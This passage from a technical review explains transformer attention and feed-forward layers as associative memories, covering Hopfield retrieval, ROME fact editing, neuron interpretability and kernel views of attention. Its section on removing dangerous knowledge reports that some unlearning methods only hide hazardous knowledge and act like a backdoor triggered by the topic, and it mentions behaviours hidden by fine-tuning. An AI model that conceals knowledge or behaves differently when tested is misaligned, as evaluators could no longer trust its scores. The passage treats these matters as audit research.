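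### Finding rare sequences in immune data

Ramsauer and colleagues also describe an application with a large number of stored patterns. A person's immune repertoire can contain around 300,000 receptor sequences, of which perhaps a handful indicate a past infection. DeepRC, a classifier built by the same group, turns each sequence into a key and uses a learned query to pick out the informative ones. Another network then classifies the resulting weighted average.

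DeepRC achieved an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, on data with a short signal planted in 0.1% of the sequences. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, scored 0.58. On real data about infection with cytomegalovirus, a common virus, the scores were much closer, at 0.832 for DeepRC and 0.825 for the support vector machine, each with an error of 0.022.

The capacity theorem encouraged the group to try attention on so many items, but the layer is ordinary softmax attention with a fixed query. Its success shows that attention can find rare signals in a large set, but not that the layer works by settling into an energy minimum.

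### Why a single update can be better

Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, found tasks where stopping after one update is the right choice, even though it looks like a shortcut if attention is memory retrieval. They gave a single attention layer a prompt of 500 clean points and one noisy point, and trained it to predict the noisy point's original position. Every prompt drew its points from a new source, such as a random flat subspace, a sphere or a set of clusters, so the layer could not memorise the answers.

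The best possible guess is the average of the original's possible positions, weighted by their probability. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the weight of a candidate x given a noisy observation ξ is proportional to exp(−‖x − ξ‖²/2σ²). If all candidates also have the same length, the weight is proportional to exp(x·ξ/σ²), because the other terms in the expanded square are the same for every candidate. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives softmax attention with β = 1/σ².

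In the two-key example, suppose the original was equally likely to be (1,0) or (0,1), the noise has variance 1, and the observation is (1,0). The probability that the original was (1,0) is then 0.731, which equals the weight after one update at β = 1. A second update lowers the weight to 0.614, although no new evidence has arrived. Exact retrieval of the first key would raise the weight to 1, which overstates the evidence.

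Training produced solutions close to this. The combined key-query and value-output matrices each became nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, which satisfies the tied-weight condition. For the flat subspaces, the product of the two multiples should in theory be 1/3 in a layer without softmax, and after training it was 0.327. For the clusters, the trained β was 5.1, whereas a simplified formula gives 10, but many combinations of the two multiples give almost the same error.

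With weights of this form, the layer's output is exactly one gradient step on a slightly rescaled Hopfield energy. Smart and colleagues also give a two-dimensional example where taking 50 steps makes the estimate worse. In that example, β is only 0.1, low enough for the energy to have a single basin, so every noisy point eventually reaches the same point.

These results are stronger evidence than the original equivalence because they concern weights that training produced. However, the tasks were designed so that one attention layer could solve them, and the layer had no residual connection. When Smart and colleagues distorted all the inputs with a fixed linear transformation, the trained weights were no longer multiples of the identity. The main prediction about the weights came from probability theory, and the Hopfield energy added an explanation of what further updates would do. Something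 similar may occur in practice, since Smart and colleagues cite Trockman and Kolter, who found that some heads in trained transformers have matrices close to the identity.

### Transformers built around an energy

Several groups have used the equivalence to design new networks. The Energy Transformer (Hoover et al., 2023) uses Hopfield energies in a deep network for tasks such as classification. More recent designs are closer to ordinary language models.

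Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, start from a version of the continuous network that has a second set of variables, h, for the match between the state and each pattern. Standard attention corresponds to the case where h adjusts instantly. If it adjusts gradually, each layer combines its own attention scores with those of earlier layers:

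hₙ = α′hₙ₋₁ + (1 − α′)qₙKₙᵀ

Here n is the layer, Kₙ holds the keys, and α′ sets how much the layer keeps from the previous layer. The layer then applies the softmax to hₙ. A similar constant, α, balances the old token vector against the attention output. The change adds no trained weights and little computation.

Masumura and Taki trained GPT-2 models from scratch on Wikipedia text, with both constants set to 0.5. Perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens, fell from 22.87 to 20.70 for the small model and from 20.85 to 19.61 for the medium one. In a more modern Llama-style model, it fell only from 14.49 to 14.29. A vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 77.1% with the constants set to 0.7.

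The token vectors also became less alike, and Masumura and Taki think this reduction in rank collapse explains the gains. They prove that the modified network has a higher upper limit on the differences between tokens, but a higher limit doesn't guarantee larger differences. An experiment on a four-layer image classifier without residual connections gives better support, since the change raised accuracy from 32% to 64%. At 12 layers, however, both versions performed at chance.

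It is less clear whether the Hopfield derivation was essential. Others had already passed attention scores between layers for practical reasons. Masumura and Taki varied α and α′ separately to show that both matter. But they did this in their smallest vision model on CIFAR-100, an image benchmark where ordinary attention scored higher than their version (73.1% against 72.0%). They also left the key and value weights untied, which they note breaks an assumption behind the proof that energy always falls, so the proof does not cover their successful design.

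Xu and colleagues kept the weights tied, which halves the number of parameters in an attention layer. In language models with hundreds of millions of parameters, this increased perplexity only slightly compared with Llama-style models of the same width. They then added a second step on each layer's energy, keeping the keys fixed. The second step consistently helped, and some of these attention layers did better than the standard ones despite having fewer parameters. Running an ordinary layer twice brought little or no gain. A third step didn't reliably help, which they attribute to the difficulty of training through more steps.

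This need not contradict the finding that one step is best, because Smart and colleagues repeated a layer trained for one step, while Xu and colleagues trained their layers with both steps in place. The tied layers needed an extra diagonal term in the QK matrix to perform well, and the models used simpler position information because rotary embeddings complicate the energy. The results show that a language model can work well under the energy constraints, but not that ordinary training leads to weights that satisfy them.

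The Hopfield view passes the intervention test because of these designs, and the benefit of a second energy step was a prediction that could have failed. The view has not led to any energy-based tool for examining trained networks, and none of this work has given safety teams anything new to check.

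## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

An attention layer computes its keys and values from the tokens in the prompt, so its memory lasts only as long as the prompt. Yet a language model can complete "The capital of Canada is" when Ottawa doesn't appear in the prompt, so the information must be somewhere in the weights. Feed-forward layers hold most of a transformer's weights, and their formula, like attention's, has the form of a lookup. Researchers have used this lookup form to rewrite single facts in trained models, although models turned out to store facts less neatly than the formula suggests.

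### Attention over fixed keys

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the layer without its bias terms as

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

This is the memory form from the first section, with K for W₁, V for the transpose of W₂, and f for the nonlinear function g. The rows of K and V are the keys and values. If f were the softmax, this would be attention with the token's own vector x as the query. Unlike in attention, the keys and values are learned weights that stay the same for every prompt, and the coefficients f(x·kᵢ) need not sum to one.

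With the earlier keys (1,0) and (0,1), values 2 and 4, and an f that replaces negative numbers with zero, the feed-forward layer returns 2 for the query (1,0), while softmax attention returns 2.54. For the query (−1,−1), which matches neither key, the feed-forward layer returns 0, but attention still returns the average, 3. A feed-forward layer can therefore leave the residual stream unchanged when no key matches, without a sink.

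Irie and colleagues credit the observation that feed-forward layers have the form of key-value memories to Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer. In 2019, Sukhbaatar and colleagues merged feed-forward and attention layers by giving attention an extra set of trainable keys and values that don't depend on the input. But a feed-forward layer has this form even when its weights are random, so the form alone doesn't show what a trained layer has learned. Geva and colleagues were the first to study systematically what a trained layer's keys and values contain.

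### What the keys and values contain

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer language model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 4,096 keys (65,536 in total), and the researchers sampled 10 per layer. For each sampled key, they computed the coefficient f(x·kᵢ) for every prefix of every training sentence and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and labelled each pattern as shallow (such as a shared last word) or semantic (a shared topic).

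The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the fragments. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns became more common from layer 10 upwards, and a key in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. Only one person labelled each key, and the study included no comparison with random directions, which might also pick out fragments with something in common.

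Geva and colleagues interpreted each value by multiplying it by the output embedding, much as direct logit attribution does for a head, and finding the token whose score it raised most. If the layer stores which word follows which text, this token should match the next word in the fragment that triggers the corresponding key most strongly. It almost never did in layers 1 to 10, but agreement rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but still low for a memory whose values supposedly contain the next word.

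Some values did much better. Geva and colleagues picked the 100 values with the most confident predictions, 97 of which were in the upper layers. For 46 of the 100, the predicted token followed at least one of the corresponding key's top 50 fragments. One value predicted "part" and was right for 92% of its key's top fragments, such as one ending in "owing in large".

A typical input also activates many keys at once, between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value. When a value did agree with the layer, the token was often a common word such as "the", or the text was only a few words long. So the model seems to store some frequent continuations in single neurons, but to combine hundreds of values for most of its predictions.

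### Causal tracing

Neither the keys' labels nor the values' predictions show where a model gets a particular fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method for finding out, called causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record all its internal vectors.
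2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put one recorded vector back in place, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

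Meng and colleagues also froze the feed-forward outputs at their noisy values while restoring the stream. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then no longer helped, which suggests that it affects the answer there through later feed-forward layers. Freezing attention in the same way had no comparable effect. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network look up the subject's properties at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

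### The rank-one edit

If a feed-forward layer stores facts as a key-value memory, changing that layer should change a fact stored there. Meng and colleagues treat the layer's second matrix, W₂, as an outer-product memory. Their key is the whole vector of neuron activations, k = g(W₁x), so a fact is a pattern across all the neurons, whereas in Geva and colleagues' account each neuron has its own key.

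Suppose training chose W = W₂ to minimise the squared error ‖WK − V‖², where the columns of K and V are all the keys and values that the layer has to store. We now want a matrix Ŵ that returns a new value v\* for the key k\* and disturbs everything else as little as possible. Write Ŵ = W + D. Because W already minimises the error, the cross terms vanish and

‖(W + D)K − V‖² = ‖WK − V‖² + ‖DK‖²

The task is therefore to minimise ‖DK‖² while requiring Dk\* = r, where r = v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the new value and the one that the memory currently returns. With C = KKᵀ, a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives DC = Λk\*ᵀ, and so D = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. The requirement on k\* then fixes Λ:

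Ŵ = W + r(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column times a single row, so the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

In the two-key example, W is the row (2, 4). Suppose we want the key (0.6, 0.8) to return 10. It currently returns 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4, so r is 5.6. If the layer uses the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the edit adds 5.6 × (0.6, 0.8). The new matrix is (5.36, 8.48). The edited key now returns 10, but (1, 0) returns 5.36 instead of 2, and (0, 1) returns 8.48 instead of 4. With this C, the formula is the correction that Schlag and colleagues built into their networks.

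Suppose the layer uses the first key nine times as often as the second. C then has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, C⁻¹k\* is (0.067, 0.8), and the new matrix is about (2.55, 10.59). The new key still returns 10. The frequent key's output rises only from 2 to 2.55, because nearly all the damage falls on the rare key. In a language model, Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text, so an edit should do the least harm on text that resembles Wikipedia.

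They get k\* by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over several contexts. They find v\* by ordinary optimisation, searching for the layer output that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it completes "{subject} is a". So they use the memory formula only in the last step, to write v\* into the weights.

### What the edits achieved

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They measured how often the edited model preferred the false answer to the true one, for the original prompt and for paraphrases. They also checked whether it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects that should not change. These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately:

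| Method | False answer preferred | Also for paraphrases | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Dai and colleagues' "knowledge neurons" method hardly worked here. They had argued that between two and five neurons hold each fact. Fine-tuning inserted the false fact but also spread it to other subjects, which ROME mostly avoided. After the ROME edit, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as working in medicine.

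Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a way to study how models store facts, not as a practical tool, since it changes one fact at a time. A successor, MEMIT, edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. Human raters found text from models edited with ROME more consistent with the inserted fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text from models edited with constrained fine-tuning.

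ROME's success is weaker evidence about feed-forward layers than it looks, because its derivation doesn't depend on anything specific to them. Any matrix is an outer-product memory for some set of keys. On this basis, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same edit to three different matrices in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

### Tracing and editing come apart

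Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best where tracing finds the fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) completes correctly, they compared the tracing effect at a given layer with the success of a ROME edit at that layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

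Hase and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in edit success each factor explains. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%. Tracing may have explained so little partly because there was little variation to explain. Edits achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement on average at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the failures in the last layer. However, the results were similar when they scored edits on paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or another dataset.

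They also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. Tracing was hardly more useful for erasing facts, though one would expect a fact's location to matter most there. It was most useful when the edit copied the tracing set-up by forcing the model to give the correct answer from a noisy subject. Even then, it explained only about 3% of the variation beyond what the layer explained.

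Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to store it. Since every layer adds to the same stream, a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others contribute. They still credit tracing with identifying the last subject token as the place to edit. But a successful edit doesn't confirm that the edited layer stored the fact, although Meng and colleagues had read their results that way.

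### Whether the stored patterns are facts

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) doubted that these layers store facts. They applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar in BERT and found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for the plural "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "both" and "several".

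But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") though it more often precedes a plural one. The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Removing such neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's word choices. On facts, Yao and colleagues had found that the same method succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

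ROME changed the target answer in 96% to 100% of Niu and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, but the change did not carry over to closely related statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". Yao and colleagues tested the consequences of edits, such as which city someone studied in after an edit changed their university. Editing methods succeeded on about 50% of these questions, compared with 90% of simple paraphrases.

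Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Their results are good evidence that an edit falls short of what we would mean by changing someone's belief. They don't refute the memory view, though, since an outer-product memory should fail in these ways. Such a memory retrieves a value from its key but not the reverse, and Meng and colleagues had already noted that each direction of a fact needs its own edit. If "tooth pain" produces different activations from "toothache", it is a different key, and we shouldn't expect the edit to affect it.

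The original account faces a harder problem because the division of labour it describes does not always appear. When Niu and colleagues repeated causal tracing on grammatical agreement, they could not separate an early stage in the feed-forward layers from a late one in attention. They also found no such separation for many facts.

### How many associations fit

If a fact is a pattern across neurons, a layer can hold far more facts than it has neurons. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a construction by Bietti and colleagues, who replace the feed-forward layer with a single matrix:

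W = Σ log p(u|v) · w_U(u) w_E(v)ᵀ

The sum runs over all pairs of tokens, where p(u|v) is the probability that token u follows token v, w_E(v) is the embedding of v, and w_U(u) is the output vector for u. If the embeddings are nearly at right angles to each other, multiplying W by the embedding of v returns the sum of the output vectors of all possible next tokens, each weighted by its log-probability. W therefore stores the bigram table from path expansion as an outer-product memory.

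The embeddings can only be nearly at right angles, because there are more tokens than dimensions. Exact retrieval would limit the memory to as many keys as a key has entries, but a language model only needs the right token to score higher than every other token. A rough calculation gives the limit in that case. Suppose W stores N pairs of random keys with m entries and random values with d entries, all of length one. Multiplying W by the first key gives

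Wk₁ = v₁ + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·k₁)

where the sum runs over the other pairs. The right token scores about 1. The sum gives each wrong token a random score with a typical size of √(N/md), and the highest of these among a few hundred thousand tokens is about five times the typical size. The right token therefore usually wins as long as N is below about md/25.

For one layer of the model that Geva and colleagues studied, m is 4,096 and d is 1,024, which allows about 168,000 associations, compared with 4,096 if each neuron held one. Capacity grows with the number of weights rather than the number of neurons only if each association is spread over many neurons. Real activations overlap more than random keys do, which lowers the limit, but training may find better arrangements than a plain sum, which would raise it. The calculation estimates only how much the layer could store, not how training uses that capacity.

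### Whether a neuron is a memory slot

Until recently, most interpretability researchers believed that models spread concepts over neurons in this way. This idea, called superposition, explained why single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons and trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features that are easier to interpret.

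Several results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the result stated in its title. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations using neurons need no more units than explanations using autoencoder features. They also traced behaviours to circuits of about 100 neurons.

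In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, went further and argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the original evidence for superposition. The essay, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives estimates for neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Current models usually multiply two matches to get a neuron's coefficient, so each value has in effect two keys:

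FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x·gᵢ)(x·uᵢ) vᵢ

The coefficient can then be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs separately, as "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how you distinguish one job from two and how many weak activations you count.

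The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has firmer tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, a second model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Geva and colleagues' labels described examples already chosen for strong activation and were not put through any such test.

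In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap explain why neurons may have seemed less interpretable than they are. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes unrelated concepts if judged by what activates it, but in both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream. When judged by their outputs, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

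They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Geva and colleagues had suggested that values in the lower layers might fail to predict the next word because those layers represent tokens differently. That explanation now seems less likely, at least for current models. A lower-layer value may instead add a concept that later layers use, without predicting the next word itself.

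This evidence supports the view that individual neurons are interpretable, but not that each one stores a fact. Shone and Dunlap report that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. This counts against the claim that two to five neurons store a fact, and is consistent with Hase and colleagues' suggestion that many layers contribute.

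A single prediction also involves a large number of neurons. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward layers, called experts. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compares 23 open models using the same limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of these neurons has a clear description, a full account of one token would be far too long to read. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' small circuits, because a circuit explains one behaviour and not the whole prediction.

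### Removing dangerous knowledge

If feed-forward layers store facts, developers might be able to make a model unlearn dangerous ones by deleting them where they are stored. The results on editing give reasons to doubt that a local deletion would be enough. Tracing helped little in choosing where to erase a fact, many neurons contribute to each fact, and an edit made with one wording of a question can fail to change the model's answer to another.

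Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model to see how the training had lowered test scores and whether the knowledge was still there. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some seem to work like a backdoor, in which the model learns to recognise the forbidden topic and then behaves differently. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge is therefore poor evidence that a model no longer contains it. This matters most for open models, since anyone can retrain or alter them after release.

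The same study found other uses for neurons in safety work. Neurons chosen by their triggers and outputs, with no further training, detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by fine-tuning.

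The memory view passes the tool test because interpreting neurons by what they add to the residual stream now helps with auditing. It passes the safety test because of the finding on unlearning. Its best-known prediction, that values contain the next word, held only weakly and only in the upper layers. ROME reliably changes the targeted answer, but it fails the stricter intervention test because it works at layers where tracing does not find the fact and does not work on close rewordings.

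## Attention as kernel smoothing and as a recurrent network

A feed-forward layer uses the same keys for every prompt, but an attention layer makes new keys from each prompt and has to estimate an output from them. Statisticians have a similar problem when they predict a value at an unmeasured point. In 1964, Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed averaging the existing measurements, with more weight on nearby ones. Softmax attention uses almost the same formula. With a simpler measure of nearness, a running total can replace the list of past tokens, and attention becomes a recurrent network. The statistical view has mostly led to new variants of attention, while researchers have also used the recurrent view to predict failures that they then found in trained models.

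### The Nadaraya–Watson estimator

Given measurements at positions xᵢ with values yᵢ, the estimate at a new position x is

m(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

The function K, called the kernel, measures how close two positions are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²), where the bandwidth h controls how quickly the weights fall with distance.

To get attention, let the query be the new position, the keys the measured positions and the value vectors the measurements, and set h² = √d. Expanding the square gives

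exp(q·kᵢ/√d) = exp(−‖q − kᵢ‖²/2√d) · exp(‖q‖²/2√d) · exp(‖kᵢ‖²/2√d)

The left-hand side is the attention weight before the softmax divides by the total. The first factor on the right is the Gaussian kernel. The second is the same for every key, so the division cancels it. The third cancels only if all keys have the same length, so attention is exactly a Nadaraya–Watson estimate with a Gaussian kernel only in that case.

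The two-key example meets this condition, since (1,0) and (0,1) both have length one. The scores there are not scaled, so h is 1. The squared distances from the query (1,0) are 0 and 2, and the kernel values are 1 and 0.368. The estimate is (1 × 2 + 0.368 × 4) / 1.368 = 2.54, as before.

If the second key is changed to (3,0), the first key still matches the query exactly, and the Gaussian kernel gives it 88% of the weight. Attention instead gives 88% to the second key, because its dot product with the query is 3, while the first key's is 1. Attention can therefore give more weight to a long key than to a closer one, which is also why Bismuth's dot-product graph transformers formed sinks.

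### Separate projections for queries and keys

Strictly speaking, a kernel must be symmetric, so that K(x, y) = K(y, x), and positive semidefinite, meaning it behaves like a dot product between features of x and y. Attention compares tokens with exp((W_Q x)·(W_K y)/√d), which usually changes when the tokens are swapped. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) shows that dot-product attention can learn any asymmetric indefinite kernel, which puts it outside classical kernel theory.

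Attention therefore loses two guarantees. For a proper kernel, the representer theorem guarantees that the best-fitting function in a very large class is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the data points. This theorem does not cover attention, so "Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines" supplies a new version. The second guarantee is consistency, which means that the Nadaraya–Watson estimate converges to the true average value at x if the measurements are independent and the bandwidth shrinks at a suitable rate as the number of measurements grows. The proof relies on the weight concentrating on measurements close to x, but a previous-token head puts its weight on the previous token, which may be nothing like the current one.

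One could rescue part of the second guarantee by treating queries and keys as points in one space. Attention with keys of equal length would then estimate the average value of tokens whose key equals the query. But the tokens of a text are not independent, and the bandwidth does not shrink as the text gets longer, so attention averages over more tokens instead of closer ones. (This is the statistical counterpart of attention spreading out over long contexts.)

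### Which kernels work in practice

Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, wrote attention as a kernel smoother and then tried other kernels. They trained models to translate German into English, scored by BLEU (overlap with human translations, where higher is better), and to predict Wikipedia text, scored by perplexity (lower is better):

| Kernel | Translation (BLEU) | Wikipedia text (perplexity) |
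|---|---|---|
| Dot product | did not converge | did not converge |
| Squared dot product | 32.72 | 25.91 |
| Exponential (standard attention) | 33.98 | 24.10 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 24.13 |

The exponential and Gaussian kernels performed about equally well, so standard attention's extra weight on long keys seems to matter little for these results. Tsai and colleagues attribute the plain dot product's failure to negative scores. With the query (1,−1), for instance, the two example keys score 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so the average would require dividing by zero. Linear attention, as defined earlier, avoids this because it doesn't divide by the total.

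Tsai and colleagues also made queries and keys share one projection, which makes the kernel symmetric. This changed BLEU by at most 0.3 and perplexity by at most 0.34. Such small changes are surprising because a symmetric kernel favours tokens that resemble the current one, whereas an induction head at the second "Aunt" has to attend to "Sally", because of the token before it, rather than to the first "Aunt". In the Wikipedia models, however, the part of the kernel that handles position stayed asymmetric, and Tsai and colleagues did not examine individual heads, so we can't tell how these models performed about as well with the shared projection.

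The kernel view was more useful for thinking about position. The original transformer adds a position vector t to each word vector f before computing the scores. Multiplying out (f + t)·(f′ + t′) gives four terms, two of which compare a word with a position. Tsai and colleagues instead multiplied two separate kernels, one for words and one for positions, which removes those two terms. Perplexity fell from 30.97 to 24.28, and BLEU rose from 33.98 to 34.71. But Transformer-XL, which also multiplies two kernels, already had a perplexity of 24.10, and its BLEU score was slightly lower than the original design's, at 33.62. So the kernel view helped explain an improvement that other researchers had already made, and it led to a version with a third fewer weights in attention.

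It also highlighted the causal mask, which Tsai and colleagues describe as a filter on the set of measurements. Unmasked attention ignores word order, but a mask makes each token average over a different set, which gives the model some information about order. Removing position information from the masked layers of the translation model lowered BLEU only from 34.71 to 34.49. Removing it from the Wikipedia model, where every layer is masked, raised perplexity from 24.28 to 30.92, so the mask does not fully replace position information.

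### Better estimators and accounts of prompts

Statisticians have improved on the Nadaraya–Watson estimator since 1964, and several attention variants borrow their improvements. One replaces the Gaussian with a kernel derived from the Fourier integral theorem. Another uses robust density estimation, which limits the influence of unusual keys. Twicing attention, from 2025, corrects the tendency of any average to flatten differences. It smooths the values once, smooths the errors that this leaves, and adds the result back. If A is the matrix of attention weights and V holds the values, this gives

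AV + A(V − AV) = (2A − A²)V

In the earlier unmasked example, one round of attention turned the values 2 and 4 into 2.54 and 3.46. Twicing gives 2.29 and 3.71, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.42 instead of to 0.92. This could slow over-smoothing, but variants like this change the model and are little help in understanding what a head in an existing model has learned.

In 2023, Han and colleagues applied the estimator to whole prompts. They proposed that a language model given labelled examples predicts by kernel regression, averaging the examples' labels according to their similarity to the new case. They proved that Bayesian inference on such prompts approaches this formula as the number of examples grows, and reported that attention patterns and internal vectors in language models were consistent with it. This does not show that the model uses the formula, because many methods give more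 weight to similar examples. Von Oswald and colleagues add that the smoothing view covers only a single layer. A second layer computes its keys from the first layer's averages, which can produce behaviour that no single average can, as in the induction head.

### Turning the average into a recurrence

A kernel smoother normally has to keep every measurement, which is why a transformer stores the keys and values of all past tokens. It can avoid this if the kernel is a dot product of features, K(q, k) = φ(q)·φ(k), where φ turns a vector into a list of numbers. Katharopoulos and colleagues move φ(q) outside the sums, as in the outer-product identity, and keep two running totals:

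Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜφ(kₜ)ᵀ

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)

The output is Sₜφ(qₜ) divided by zₜ·φ(qₜ). The layer now needs only S and z, whose size does not depend on the length of the text, so it is a recurrent network. S corresponds to the "fast weights" of the 1990s networks mentioned earlier. Fast weights change with every token, while the trained weights stay fixed.

If φ leaves vectors unchanged and we skip the division, this is linear attention. In the two-key example, S is (2, 0) after the first token and (2, 4) after the second, so the output for the query is again 2.

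Katharopoulos and colleagues use a φ that adds 1 to each positive entry and exponentiates the others, which keeps all the weights positive. The keys become (2,1) and (1,2), and the query becomes (2,1). The weights are then 5/9 and 4/9, and the output is 2.89. Softmax attention gave 2.54, so this kernel puts less weight on the matching key than softmax does.

A squared dot product can also be written exactly in this form. Its features are all the products of two entries, which makes 4,096 for a key with 64 entries. The exponential is an infinite sum, exp(s) = 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + …, and each further power needs its own, larger set of features, so the recurrent form of softmax attention would need an infinite state. Predictions about memory limits therefore apply to models built with a finite φ, not to ordinary transformers.

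### Interference and the delta rule

Schlag and colleagues tested whether the memory overflows once it stores more associations than φ(k) has entries. They trained models on lists of 20 to 600 random key-value pairs and revealed which key to look up only at the end, so that a model could not discard the other pairs in advance.

With 64 features, errors began at about 60 pairs. Versions with 128, 256 and 384 features began to fail as the number of pairs approached the number of features. Because the failure point rose with the number of features, the failures probably didn't occur simply because longer lists were harder to learn. Softmax attention did best, though it also had trouble with more than 500 pairs.

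A second problem appears even when there is room. Suppose the key (1,0) stands for 2 and the text later changes this to 7. An additive memory goes from (2, 4) to (9, 4) and returns 9, the sum of the old and new values. Schlag and colleagues' remedy, which stores only the difference from the value currently returned, is the delta rule, a method for correcting errors from 1960:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁φ(kₜ))φ(kₜ)ᵀ

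The layer computes β, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. With β = 1, the memory becomes (7, 4) and returns 7. Each update is also a step of gradient descent on the squared retrieval error.

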